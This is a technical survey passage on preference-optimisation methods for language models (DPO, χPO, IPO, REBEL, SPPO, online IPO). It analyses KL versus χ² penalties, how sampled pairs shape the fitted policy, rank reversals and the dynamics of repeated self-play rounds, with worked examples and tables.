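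| Method | Win rate, 1.4B | KL, 1.4B | Win rate, 2.8B | KL, 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.2 | 44.9 | 44.4 | 69.0 |
| HyPO | 46.4 | 27.1 | 50.5 | 49.0 |

The KL divergence fell by 40 per cent for the smaller model and 29 per cent for the larger one. Both methods remained well below the 67.4 per cent that PPO achieved with the 2.8B model in a similar experiment by Gao and colleagues. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model may generalise better than DPO's implicit one.

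They also trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 26.0 per cent to 28.4 with DPO and 30.7 with HyPO. DPO lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO kept it at 8.09. HyPO also used a length penalty in this experiment, which may account for part of its advantage. Training took 18 hours with HyPO, compared with 3 for DPO, because HyPO had to generate fresh responses.

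### Using a stronger divergence

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) keeps the training data fixed and changes the penalty. The average coverage coefficient of a policy relative to π_ref equals 1 plus its χ² divergence from π_ref, up to a constant factor that depends on how the divergence is defined. Penalising the χ² divergence therefore directly limits how much errors on the training data can grow under the fitted policy. A KL penalty does not, because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

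χPO changes one line of DPO, replacing log z, where z = π/π_ref, with z + log z. The corresponding penalty is the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. For rewards between 0 and R, the ratio z at the optimum is then at most about 1 + R/β, whereas under the KL penalty alone it can approach exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.05, these limits are 21 and 485 million.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the effect with four responses and two candidate reward functions. The safe response has a reference probability of ½ and a reward of ½ under both functions. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of training records. One function gives the first rare response a reward of 1 and the second a reward of 0, and the other function does the reverse. The fourth response has the remaining probability and a reward of 0. There is a fair chance that the data contain neither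 rare response. Both functions then fit equally well, and the learner may pick the wrong one.

Suppose n = 1,000 and the learner picks the wrong function. At β = 0.05, DPO's optimum gives about 96 per cent of its probability to the bad rare response, while χPO's optimum gives it 0.5 per cent and the safe response over 99 per cent. A larger β lowers DPO's probability on the bad response but raises it on the fourth response, which the reference policy produces often. Even at the best β, DPO gives the safe response only about 94 per cent. The learner could equally well have picked the correct function, but the example shows how a KL penalty lets a model put almost all its probability on a response absent from its training data.

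The main theorem bounds χPO's shortfall in average reward against any policy π′ by a quantity proportional to

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi'}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where C_π′ is the average coverage coefficient of π′, |Π| the number of policies in the class, and δ the permitted probability of failure. R_max is the largest possible reward, and V_max limits the differences in the policy's implicit rewards. The data need to cover only the policy that χPO is trying to match, and the other policies in the class do not matter.

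This guarantee requires that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from π_ref, and that the policy class contain the optimum for the new penalty. Developers must also tune β to the coverage of π′, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose the ideal value from the data. The factor e^{2R_max}, which they regard as an unavoidable feature of the Bradley–Terry model, is already about 22,000 for a reward range of 5.

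χPO uses a logistic loss, but its optimum satisfies an equation with the same structure as the one for squared-loss methods:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\left(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)+c(x).$$

The term c(x) cancels within a pair, so one could also fit this equation by least squares. Xu and colleagues' analysis of the average-reward baseline leads to nearly the same equation, with a different weight on the ratio. That baseline therefore provides a similar restraint without changing the loss, as long as the data cover the responses the policy can produce.

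Huang and colleagues prove that DPO with a supervised term that keeps the reference policy's responses likely also fails in the four-response example. Earlier papers proved guarantees for this combination, but only for convex policy classes, in which any mixture of two policies is also in the class. The policies that a language model can represent do not form a convex class.

Data that cover only the optimal policy are also not enough when preferences form cycles. There may be no best response in that case, so the usual goal is a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee finding such a policy from data that cover only that policy. Their solution runs χPO repeatedly against earlier versions of itself and requires data that also cover some of the policies near the target.

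*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) gives offline guarantees for both the Bradley–Terry model and general preferences. The learner acts on its best estimate of the preferences, without added caution about poorly covered responses, which takes much less computation than the cautious methods in earlier theory. The guarantees depend on how well the dataset covers a pair of policies, because each record compares two responses.

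## Choosing pairs when no exact fit exists

If some policy matches every regression target, it has zero loss however often each pair appears in the data. It is the only policy with zero loss if the pairs link all the responses. If no policy matches every target, least squares finds a compromise among the targets, and the most frequent pairs influence it most.

If responses A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2, REBEL's targets for the log-ratio gaps are 1/β for B over A, 1/β for C over B and 2/β for C over A. The first two targets sum to the third, so one policy can match all three. If IPO instead regresses on labels from annotators who always choose the higher-reward response, every pair has the same target, 1/(2β), and no policy can match all three.

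| Pairs in the data | REBEL's gap between C and A | IPO's gap between C and A |
|---|---|---|
| Only A–B and B–C, equally often | 2/β | 1/β |
| All three pairs, equally often | 2/β | 0.67/β |
| 80% A–C, 10% each of the others | 2/β | 0.53/β |

In general, let ℓ_i be the log-ratio of response i, t_ij the average target for the gap between i and j, and n_ij the share of the data that compares them. The loss for one prompt, up to a constant, is

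$$\sum_{i<j}n_{ij}\,(\ell_i-\ell_j-t_{ij})^2.$$

Setting its derivative with respect to ℓ_i to zero gives

$$\sum_j n_{ij}\,(\ell_i-\ell_j-t_{ij})=0\qquad\text{for every } i.$$

For each response, the errors on its pairs must therefore sum to zero when each is weighted by how often its pair occurs. If all the errors can be zero, the weights don't affect the fit.

An exact fit can be impossible because the targets are not differences of any single score, as with IPO's labels above. It can also be impossible when the targets are consistent, if the model is too restricted to represent the tilted policy. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) makes the same distinction for DPO and treats the error from limited data as a third problem. More labels help only with this third problem, and a larger network can help only when the model is too restricted.

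### IPO's optimum depends on the opponents

Suppose annotators prefer response i to response j with probability p_ij. IPO's average target for the gap is then (p_ij − ½)/β. If both responses come independently from μ, the pair's frequency is proportional to μ_iμ_j. Dividing the condition above by μ_i gives

$$\ell_i-\sum_j\mu_j\ell_j=\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\sum_j\mu_j\,p_{ij}-\frac12\right).$$

The sum on the right is w(i), the win rate of response i against μ. The sum on the left is the same for every response, so it disappears when the probabilities are normalised:

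$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w(y)}{\beta}\right).$$

This is the tilted policy that the label-substitution proof leads to. The derivation shows that IPO's unique optimum is a compromise between conflicting pairs, and that the compromise depends on μ because each response's opponents are drawn from it.

Changing μ can change which response comes first. Suppose response 1 beats each of responses 2 and 3 with probability 0.6, and response 2 beats response 3 with probability 0.95. The table gives the win rates and the fitted policy for two choices of μ, with a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1.

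| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate, uniform μ | 0.567 | 0.617 | 0.317 |
| Fitted policy, uniform μ | 0.366 | 0.604 | 0.030 |
| Win rate, μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.540 | 0.485 | 0.305 |
| Fitted policy, μ = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.598 | 0.345 | 0.057 |

Response 1 beats each of the others, but under uniform sampling response 2 comes first because it beats the weak response 3 by a wider margin than response 1 does. Response 1 comes first only if response 3 makes up less than 22 per cent of the samples. Adding poor responses to a dataset can therefore change which of two good responses the model ranks higher, even with unlimited labels.

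DPO's logistic loss has the same problem. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that at DPO's optimum, the fitted policy's implied win rates against μ equal the observed ones. Like IPO, DPO therefore orders the log-ratios by win rate and reverses responses 1 and 2.

Training a separate reward model doesn't remove the dependence on the choice of pairs either. Azar and colleagues prove that DPO and RLHF have the same optimum even if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, provided that RLHF's reward model is the best Bradley–Terry fit to the same pairs. REBEL with that reward model is insensitive to the pairs used to train the policy, but not to those used to train the reward model.

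IPO and DPO differ when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO's optimum is the same for every μ that covers all responses if and only if preferences follow that model. IPO's optimum changes with μ even then, because it depends on preference probabilities, which are not additive even when the underlying rewards are.

### Ranking guarantees

Chen and colleagues ask whether IPO gives better responses higher probability. They assume a uniform reference policy. With any other reference policy, their results apply to the log-ratios, so the response with the highest log-ratio can still be less probable than others.

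A Condorcet winner is a response that beats every other response more than half the time. Chen and colleagues prove that no fixed μ always ranks the Condorcet winner first. For any μ that covers three responses, let response 1 beat both others with probability ½ + μ₃/4, and let response 2 beat response 3 with probability 1 − μ₃/4. With uniform sampling, these probabilities are 0.583 and 0.917. Response 1 is the Condorcet winner, but response 2 has the higher win rate.

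In the proof, the preferences are chosen after μ. If developers could choose μ after seeing the preferences, they could always rank the Condorcet winner first by sampling it almost every time. Its win rate would be close to ½ because it would mostly be compared with itself, while every other response would win less than half the time. In the example, the win rates would approach 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4.

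A similar method works when preferences form a cycle and there is no Condorcet winner. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. By the minimax theorem, there is a mixture of the group's members against which every member wins at least half the time. Every response outside the group wins less than half the time against this mixture, so sampling almost entirely from the mixture ranks the whole group above the rest.

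These results show that a suitable μ exists, but a developer who could already identify the Condorcet winner would have little need for IPO. Chen and colleagues argue that good responses are common in practice because people and well-trained models tend to produce them, but they leave estimating a suitable μ from data to later work.

Preserving the whole order is harder than ranking the best response first. Preferences are transitive if the responses can be ordered so that each one beats or ties with those below it. Chen and colleagues construct transitive preferences for which a suitable μ can put the best response in any position except last. They also prove that for some transitive preferences no μ preserves the order. The following probabilities illustrate this:

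| | Beats 2 | Beats 3 | Beats 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Response 2 | – | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Response 3 | – | – | 0.55 |

To keep response 1 at or above response 2, responses 1 and 2 must together make up at least half the samples. To keep response 3 at or above response 4, responses 3 and 4 must together make up at least two-thirds. No sampling distribution meets both conditions, because these shares add up to more than the whole.

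A stronger condition, strong transitivity, prevents rank reversals. It requires that whenever i ranks above j and j above k, i beats k at least as often as i beats j and at least as often as j beats k. A higher-ranked response then does at least as well as a lower-ranked one against every opponent, so its win rate is at least as high for any μ. Every Bradley–Terry model satisfies this condition. The rank-reversal example violates it because response 1 beats response 3 less often than response 2 does.

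Some properties hold for any preferences and any μ. If annotators come to prefer i to j more strongly and nothing else changes, the policy's probability of i relative to j does not fall. If two sampling distributions lead to the same policy, any mixture of them also leads to that policy.

### Skewed sampling widens the gaps

When preferences are strongly transitive, μ cannot change the order of the responses, but it still affects how far apart they are. For two responses i and j, with i ranked higher, IPO's gap is

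$$\ell_i-\ell_j=\frac1\beta\sum_k\mu_k\,(p_{ik}-p_{jk}).$$

Each term is the advantage of i over j against one opponent. The gap widens when samples move from opponents where this advantage is smaller to opponents where it is larger.

Chen and colleagues compare two sampling distributions. From the first to the second, the change in a response's probability is largest for the best response and decreases down the ranking. They prove that switching to the second distribution widens the gap between i and j if i's advantage is concentrated on strong opponents. This means that its average over the top m opponents is at least its average over all opponents for every m, and greater for some m.

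In the example with rewards 0, 1 and 2 and Bradley–Terry preferences, C's advantage over B satisfies the condition, but B's advantage over A does not. C's advantage over B is 0.231 against either C or B and 0.150 against A. B's advantage over A is 0.150 against C and 0.231 against either B or A. The table shows the effect of sampling C more often.

| Gap, times β | Uniform μ | μ of 0.6 on C, 0.3 on B, 0.1 on A |
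|---|---|---|
| C over B | 0.204 | 0.223 |
| B over A | 0.204 | 0.182 |
| C over A | 0.408 | 0.405 |

The gap at the top widens, the one at the bottom narrows, and the overall spread hardly changes.

Chen and colleagues describe a case closer to language models, where a few good responses all beat a long tail of poor ones. The good responses have Bradley–Terry rewards of at least 0, and the poor ones have rewards of at most −δ, where δ is greater than about 2.1. If H of the K responses are good, and their rewards differ by at least 8(H/K + e^{−δ}), the condition holds for every pair of good responses. With 10 good responses out of 10,000 and δ = 6, the required difference is only 0.028. Sampling the best responses more often then separates all the good ones further, which makes the model better at choosing between them but reduces the variety of its answers.

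For DPO, Chen and colleagues prove the weaker result that a small change in μ toward sampling more evenly, or toward sampling the lowest-ranked response more often, reduces a weighted average of the gaps. The effect disappears if preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, since DPO's optimum is then the same for every μ.

### How often ratings conflict

Chen and colleagues built preferences from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated model responses for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They took four responses to each of 7,497 prompts. For every pair of responses, they picked one of the five qualities at random and converted the difference in ratings into a preference probability with the sigmoid function.

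Preferences were strongly transitive on 4,924 prompts (66 per cent) and cyclic on 118 (1.6 per cent). The analysis excluded the remaining third, 2,455 prompts that fit neither category. The theorem that guarantees that the ranking stays the same does not apply to these prompts, so they would have been the most useful for testing how often a realistic change in μ reverses a ranking.

When preferences form a cycle, the response with the highest win rate can depend on how responses are sampled. In one published example, response 3 beats 1, 1 beats 2 and 2 beats 3, each with probability 0.731. Response 4 loses to 2 and 3 and ties with 1. Under uniform sampling, response 2 has the highest win rate, 0.595. If 60 per cent of samples are response 2 and the rest are split evenly among the other three, response 1 has the highest win rate, 0.608, and response 2 falls to 0.551.

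These figures are only a rough guide to human preferences. Nobody compared the responses directly, and choosing a different quality for each pair can create cycles that no annotator would produce. Chen and colleagues also did not train a language model, but used the formula for IPO's optimum to simulate many rounds of training. Preferences with cycles often led to oscillation, and strongly transitive ones often led to a loss of variety. These experiments test repeated training, so they do not directly test the theorems about a single fit.

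### A model that cannot represent the tilted policy

Even consistent rewards can lead to a bad compromise if the model is too restricted. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses and a single parameter θ. The policy's probabilities are proportional to e^θ, e^{−θ} and 1, and the reference policy is uniform (θ = 0). Raising the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 therefore lowers the probability of response 2. The rewards are 2, 3 and 1, which are equivalent to 1, 2 and 0 because only differences matter.

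They analyse DPO, but REBEL has the same difficulty. With β = 1, the gap between responses 1 and 2 is 2θ and should be −1, the gap between 1 and 3 is θ and should be 1, and the gap between 2 and 3 is −θ and should be 2. Matching these targets one at a time would require θ to be −½, 1 and −2. Let n₁₂, n₁₃ and n₂₃ be the shares of the three pairs in the data. The least-squares solution is

$$\theta=\frac{n_{13}-2n_{12}-2n_{23}}{4n_{12}+n_{13}+n_{23}}.$$

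If more than two-thirds of the pairs compare responses 1 and 3, then θ is positive and training makes the best response less likely. The table shows the results, where J is again the KL-penalised objective.

| Pairs in the data | θ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All three equally often | −0.50 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 1.199 | 1.121 |
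| 90% 1–3, 5% each of the others | 0.61 | 0.543 | 0.161 | 0.296 | 0.865 | 0.752 |
| Independent pairs from the policy being trained | −1.00 | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.418 | 1.154 |

In the third row, training on exact rewards for every response produces a policy with a lower average reward than the untrained model. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO can fail in the same way, even with unlimited data, correct Bradley–Terry preferences and a large β. They describe DPO as a projection of the true reward function onto the closest one the policy class can express, where the pair counts determine how closeness is measured. This projection is the logistic counterpart of the weighted least-squares compromise. RLHF with the true reward cannot lower the average reward, because the policy can always stay at the reference, where there is no penalty.

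The last row of the table has the highest J that this model can reach. Drawing fresh, independent pairs as the policy changes leads to this maximum, because a squared-loss fit to responses from the current policy follows the gradient of J even if the model cannot match every target (see the first section). A single batch of pairs from the reference policy gives only θ = −½.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, which keeps the original pairs but adds variables to the implicit rewards. These variables can change the rewards only in directions that, to first order, do not affect the best policy in the class. In the example, this means adding the same number c to the implicit rewards of responses 1 and 2. With θ = −½ and c = 1.5, the implicit rewards are exactly 1, 2 and 0, so the pair frequencies no longer matter. For general β, this θ becomes −1/(2β), which is the best value when β is large,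 but at β = 1 the best θ is about −1. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO consistently agreed with held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

It is less clear how often large models are too restricted to fit the targets exactly. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible prompts and responses, so it cannot represent every policy. But it often has many more parameters than training pairs, and with only one pair per prompt, the targets for a prompt cannot contradict each other. The compromise then comes from similar responses to different prompts, which the network tends to treat alike because its parameters are shared.

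Training methods, as well as model size, can limit how closely a model fits its targets. Hu, He and Wipf (2024), in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that the equivalence between the DPO loss and the KL-penalised objective no longer strictly holds with constraints such as early stopping or weight decay. Pair frequencies can therefore affect the fit even when the network is large enough to match every target, because training may stop before the network matches them all.

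### Common ways of choosing pairs

IPO's formula requires two independent responses from the same distribution, which need not be the reference policy.

| How developers choose a pair | Independent and from the same distribution? | What IPO fits |
|---|---|---|
| Two random samples from the reference policy | Yes | Win rate against the reference policy |
| Two random samples from another model | Yes | Win rate against that model |
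| Two random samples from the current policy | Yes | Win rate against the current policy |
| One sample from each of two models | No | For distinct responses, win rate against the other model |
| Best and worst of several samples | No | A compromise among extreme pairs |

If the model can match every reward difference and the pairs link all the responses, a REBEL fit has the same optimum under all of these ways of choosing pairs. When the fit is imperfect, however, REBEL's theorem on coverage implies that some choices are better than others.

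Pairing only the highest- and lowest-scoring samples gives each pair a clear difference in quality but omits most of the comparisons in the middle. If developers draw five samples and no scores tie, a response of median quality is one-eighth as likely to appear in the training data as one at the very top or bottom. In the rank-reversal example, if developers ranked all three responses to a prompt by their win rates against one another, they would keep responses 2 and 3 and discard response 1, which ranks in the middle even though it beats both.

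A simple remedy for IPO is to estimate every response's win rate before discarding any, and to regress on the difference between the pair's win rates instead of the label. Each regression target is then the difference between two values of the same score, so the choice of pairs no longer changes the target policy if an exact fit is possible. This requires more comparisons from the judge, but developers who rank five samples with a preference model have usually made them already.

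REBEL is safe from this selection effect only if the reward function gives a response the same score each time. If the scores contain random noise, the highest-scoring of five samples is likely to be scored too high and the lowest-scoring too low. Selection therefore exaggerates the difference between them, because the noise in the chosen scores no longer averages to zero. Scoring the chosen pair again with fresh noise would remove this bias.

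Developers often reuse preference data from an older or stronger model. If both responses in each pair come independently from that model, IPO's derivation still holds, but the fitted policy favours responses that beat that model's typical answers. In the rank-reversal example, comparison with a weak model's answers favours response 2, which does best against response 3.

Pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's can also hide quality differences among the strong model's answers. Suppose the strong model produces two answers equally often, the first always beats the second, and both always beat every answer from the weak model. If every pair contains one answer from each model, IPO fits the same log-ratio to both strong answers because they have the same win rate against the weak model. With pairs sampled independently from an equal mixture of the two models, IPO would give the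 better answer a log-ratio higher by 0.25/β. REBEL distinguishes the two answers even with the original pairs, because its regression targets use each answer's reward.

DPO also learns from how the preferred and rejected answers differ as groups. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) derives DPO's optimum without assuming a Bradley–Terry model and finds that training shifts probability towards responses that are more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. If one model writes most of the preferred answers, the policy can learn to imitate that model's style, whatever the quality of the individual answers. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that DPO and RLHF can reach very different policies as a result.

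Two independent samples from the current policy satisfy IPO's assumption, and they help a restricted model reach the right compromise for a given reward. But as the policy improves, IPO's win rate is measured against the policy's own recent, better responses. As samples concentrate on good responses, the gaps between those responses' win rates can also widen. Mixing in samples from a fixed distribution limits this effect, as long as both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same mixture. Taking one response from the current policy and the other from a fixed dataset violates IPO's assumption, although REBEL allows it.

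### Prompts on which the reference policy is already good

Choosing better pairs cannot fix every problem with these losses. In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) consider a reference policy that is already optimal on some prompts and poor on others. They prove, under mild assumptions about the labels, that if minimising a DPO-type loss moves the policy closer to the optimum where it was poor, it also moves the policy away from the optimum where it was already optimal. The theorem covers DPO, IPO and any similar loss that depends only on how much training has changed the probability of the preferred response relative to that of the rejected one.

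The loss measures change from the reference policy, so at the start of training it has the same value on every pair, whether the reference policy is good or bad. For almost any set of preferences, widening some gap then reduces the loss.

How serious this is depends on what "optimal" means. Hu and colleagues mean a policy that produces responses in proportion to human preferences. Suppose annotators prefer y₁ to y₂ with probability 0.8, and the reference policy already matches this, producing y₁ with probability 0.8 and y₂ with probability 0.2. At β = 1, IPO raises the probability of y₁ to 0.844 and DPO to 0.941. At β = 0.1, IPO raises it to 0.988.

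RLHF and REBEL with the exact Bradley–Terry reward would also raise it to 0.941 at β = 1, because the KL-penalised objective always shifts probability towards responses with higher rewards. The tilted policy itself therefore differs from the reference policy, and changing the pairs or the regression method would not remove that difference. A developer who wants to match the proportions of human preferences needs a different objective.

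Labels cause a further problem when the reference policy's answers to a prompt are all equally good. The tilted policy then equals the reference policy, and REBEL's targets are zero. IPO's targets also average zero over many annotators, but with a single label, IPO trains the policy to favour whichever answer the annotator happened to choose.

Hu and colleagues propose EXPO, a family of losses that combine a preference term with an explicit penalty for leaving the reference policy, instead of deriving an implicit reward from log-ratios. They prove that these losses can preserve the reference policy on prompts where it is good while improving it on prompts where it is poor, and they report higher win rates than DPO-based methods on real preference data.

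## Repeating the fit on the model's own outputs

A developer who can score new responses can repeat the fit as often as they like. As in REBEL, each round samples responses from the current model π_t, scores them and fits the log-ratios to the resulting targets, which gives π_{t+1}. If the developer keeps the original reference policy and the same reward, every round has the same target, and repetition only improves the data, because later samples include responses that the model has become more likely to produce. If the developer instead uses π_{t+1} as the reference for the next round, the target changes every round.

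### Each round adds another tilt

Suppose the reward is fixed, each fit is exact, and the reference is replaced every round. Then π_1 is proportional to π_0 exp(r/β), π_2 is proportional to π_1 exp(r/β), and after T rounds

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{T\,r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

*Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that T exact rounds at β are the same as one round at β/T. Each round penalises only the distance from the latest model, so the penalty for leaving the original model weakens with each round. The table shows this for the three-response example with β = 1. The last column is the original objective J, with the KL penalty measured from the original model.

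| Rounds | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from previous model | KL from original model | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.700 | – | 0 | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 | 1.350 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 1.027 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 | 1.764 | 0.179 | 0.915 | 0.849 |
| 3 | 0.006 | 0.069 | 0.925 | 1.919 | 0.064 | 1.290 | 0.629 |

The first round reaches the highest possible J. The second raises the average reward but lowers J, and after the third, J is lower than it was for the untrained model. The KL divergence from the previous model shrinks every round, so a developer who monitored only that number would think training was converging.

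This drift is desirable if the only goal is to maximize reward. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (2026) proves that each exact round reduces the KL divergence of the optimal policy from the model by at least the KL divergence between the new model and the old one. In the example, the optimal policy always answers C, and its divergence from the model falls from 1.609 to 0.637 and then to 0.222.

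One round at β/T has the same target as T rounds at β, so the advantage of repetition must come from the data. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (2026) studies a method that fits the same targets by weighted supervised learning, and concludes that repetition helps when the reference policy covers the good responses weakly but not when it doesn't cover them at all. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 1. Eight samples then include a correct answer 0.8 per cent of the time. Each exact round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e, so after five rounds the model is right 13 per cent of the time, and eight samples include a correct answer 67 per cent of the time. A single round at β = 0.2 has the same target, but the model would have to learn it from samples that almost never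 include a correct answer. Correct answers are also rare in the early rounds at β = 1, so those rounds come close to the exact update only if the model also learns from similar problems.

### SPPO and the Nash equilibrium

SPPO uses the win rate against the current model as its reward, so the reward changes every round along with the reference. Its exact update is

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)}{\beta}\right),$$

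where p(y ≻ π_t|x) is that win rate. This is the multiplicative-weights update, which Freund and Schapire analysed in 1999 as a way of playing repeated games.

In this game, two players each choose a policy and try to have its response preferred over the other's. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Because the game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium in which both players use the same policy, and that policy wins at least half the time against every other. Such a policy exists even when preferences form a cycle and no single response is best.

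Wu and colleagues prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches such an equilibrium at a rate of 1/√T, provided that β grows in proportion to √T. Their proof implies a bound on how often the average policy, π̄_T, beats any opponent π:

$$p(\bar\pi_T\succ\pi)\;\ge\;\frac12-\frac{1}{4\beta}-\frac{\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1)}{T},$$

where π_1 is the starting model. The second term is the cost of taking large steps. The third is the cost of starting far from the opponent, and more rounds reduce it. If K is the KL divergence in the third term, the best choice of β is ½√(T/K), and the shortfall from ½ is then at most √(K/T).

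This guarantee is too weak to explain SPPO's results. For an opponent that always gives one particular 200-token response, to which the starting model assigns an average probability of 0.6 per token, K is about 100. Reducing the shortfall to five percentage points would then take about 40,000 rounds, but the experiments ran three. They also used β = 0.001, which makes the second term 250, so the bound guarantees nothing.

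The theorem also assumes that each regression has an exact solution in the policy class and that training finds it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this requires an expressive model and data that cover the possible responses well. The theorem uses the true value of log Z, while SPPO in practice uses a constant. Its guarantee is for the average policy, which a developer could deploy only by keeping every model and picking one at random for each response, whereas SPPO deploys the last model. *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* gives a guarantee for imperfect rounds with a fixed reward, but it also applies to the mixture of models rather than the final one.

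### IPO with self-generated pairs

In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) keep the original reference and change only the source of the pairs. Their online IPO draws both responses independently from the current policy and uses a preference model to label them.

For pairs from a fixed distribution μ, IPO's gradient is zero only at the tilted policy for the win rate against μ. Online IPO uses the same gradient with μ equal to the current policy, because it does not differentiate through the sampling. Training can therefore come to rest only at a policy that satisfies

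$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{p(y\succ\pi\mid x)}{\beta}\right).$$

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so it is the best reply to itself and therefore the Nash equilibrium of a regularised game. Each player's payoff in this game is its win rate, minus β times its own KL divergence from the reference, plus β times its opponent's. Calandriello and colleagues also prove that online IPO's average gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of self-play, where a policy improves its payoff in this game against a copy of itself.

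This equilibrium retains the original KL penalty, unlike SPPO's. In the three-response example with Bradley–Terry preferences and β = 0.1, a single IPO fit to pairs from the reference policy gives C a probability of 0.789. The online equilibrium gives C 0.831, because C's advantage over B is larger against strong opponents. Exact SPPO rounds would raise C's probability towards 1.

Online DPO and online IPO generally have different resting points. If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, the ordinary RLHF solution is a resting point of online DPO. With only two possible responses, the DPO and IPO resting points are the same only if annotators are indifferent between the two responses.

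A variant called IPO-MD draws both responses from a mixture of the current policy and the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(y\mid x)^{1-m}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{m}.$$

With m = 0, IPO-MD is online IPO, and with m = 1 the policy learns to beat the reference. At IPO-MD's fixed point, the policy is the best reply to its own mixture with the reference, and that mixture is the equilibrium of the regularised game with β replaced by β/(1 − m). With m = 0.25, for example, the penalty in that game is one-third larger. Sampling exactly from the mixture would require a sum over all responses, so Calandriello and colleagues mix the log-probabilities of the policy and the reference one token at a time, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

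They tested these methods on summarising articles, with a 770-million-parameter policy, a 3-billion-parameter preference model and PaLM 2 as the judge. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won against three others. RL here is a regularised policy gradient with a reward model.

| Method | Against online DPO | Against online IPO | Against RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online IPO | 60.8 | – | 79.1 |
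| IPO-MD | 60.0 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

Mixing in the reference brought no visible benefit, since the difference between IPO and IPO-MD is smaller than the standard deviation of 2.4 points. However, Calandriello and colleagues tried only two values of m, 0.125 and 0.25. The large margin over RL is partly due to the set-up. They chose the RL checkpoint at 10,000 training steps, then picked the best checkpoint of every other method, from up to 30,000 steps, by its performance against that RL model. The comparison with online DPO is fairer because both methods went through the same selection.

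### Partly updated references and mixed sampling

Calandriello and colleagues' result identifies where training can stop but does not show that it gets there. Chen and colleagues studied what happens over many exact rounds. Their model covers fixed references, fully replaced ones and everything in between:

$$\pi_{t+1}\;\propto\;\pi_t^{\alpha}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}^{1-\alpha}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w_t}{\beta}\right).$$

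The number α sets how far the reference follows the current model, from α = 0 (fixed) to α = 1 (fully replaced). The win rate w_t is measured against a mixture of responses, with a share λ from the current model and the rest from a fixed source. SPPO's exact update has α = 1 and λ = 1.

With a fixed reward, the tilts from successive rounds add up to 1 + α + α² + …, which approaches 1/(1 − α). A partly updated reference therefore leads to the same policy as a fixed reference with β(1 − α) in place of β. The same holds for win rates if training settles down, because setting π_{t+1} equal to π_t in the update gives

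$$\pi\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp\!\left(\frac{w}{\beta(1-\alpha)}\right).$$

The table gives the final probability of C in the three-response example, first for the fixed reward and then for win rates against the current model.

| α | Fixed reward, β = 1 | Win rate, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.529 | 0.831 |
| 0.5 | 0.801 | 0.984 |
| 0.9 | 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Oscillation when preferences form a cycle

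Suppose response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 3 beats 1, each with probability ½ + a. If the reference policy and the fixed source are uniform, the uniform policy is a fixed point. Chen and colleagues prove that it is unstable if

$$\alpha^2+\frac{a^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1.$$

Near the uniform policy, each round rotates any deviation and multiplies its size by the square root of the left-hand side. If that factor exceeds 1, the policy spirals away from uniform. This happens for every β when the reference is fully replaced and at least some responses come from the current model.

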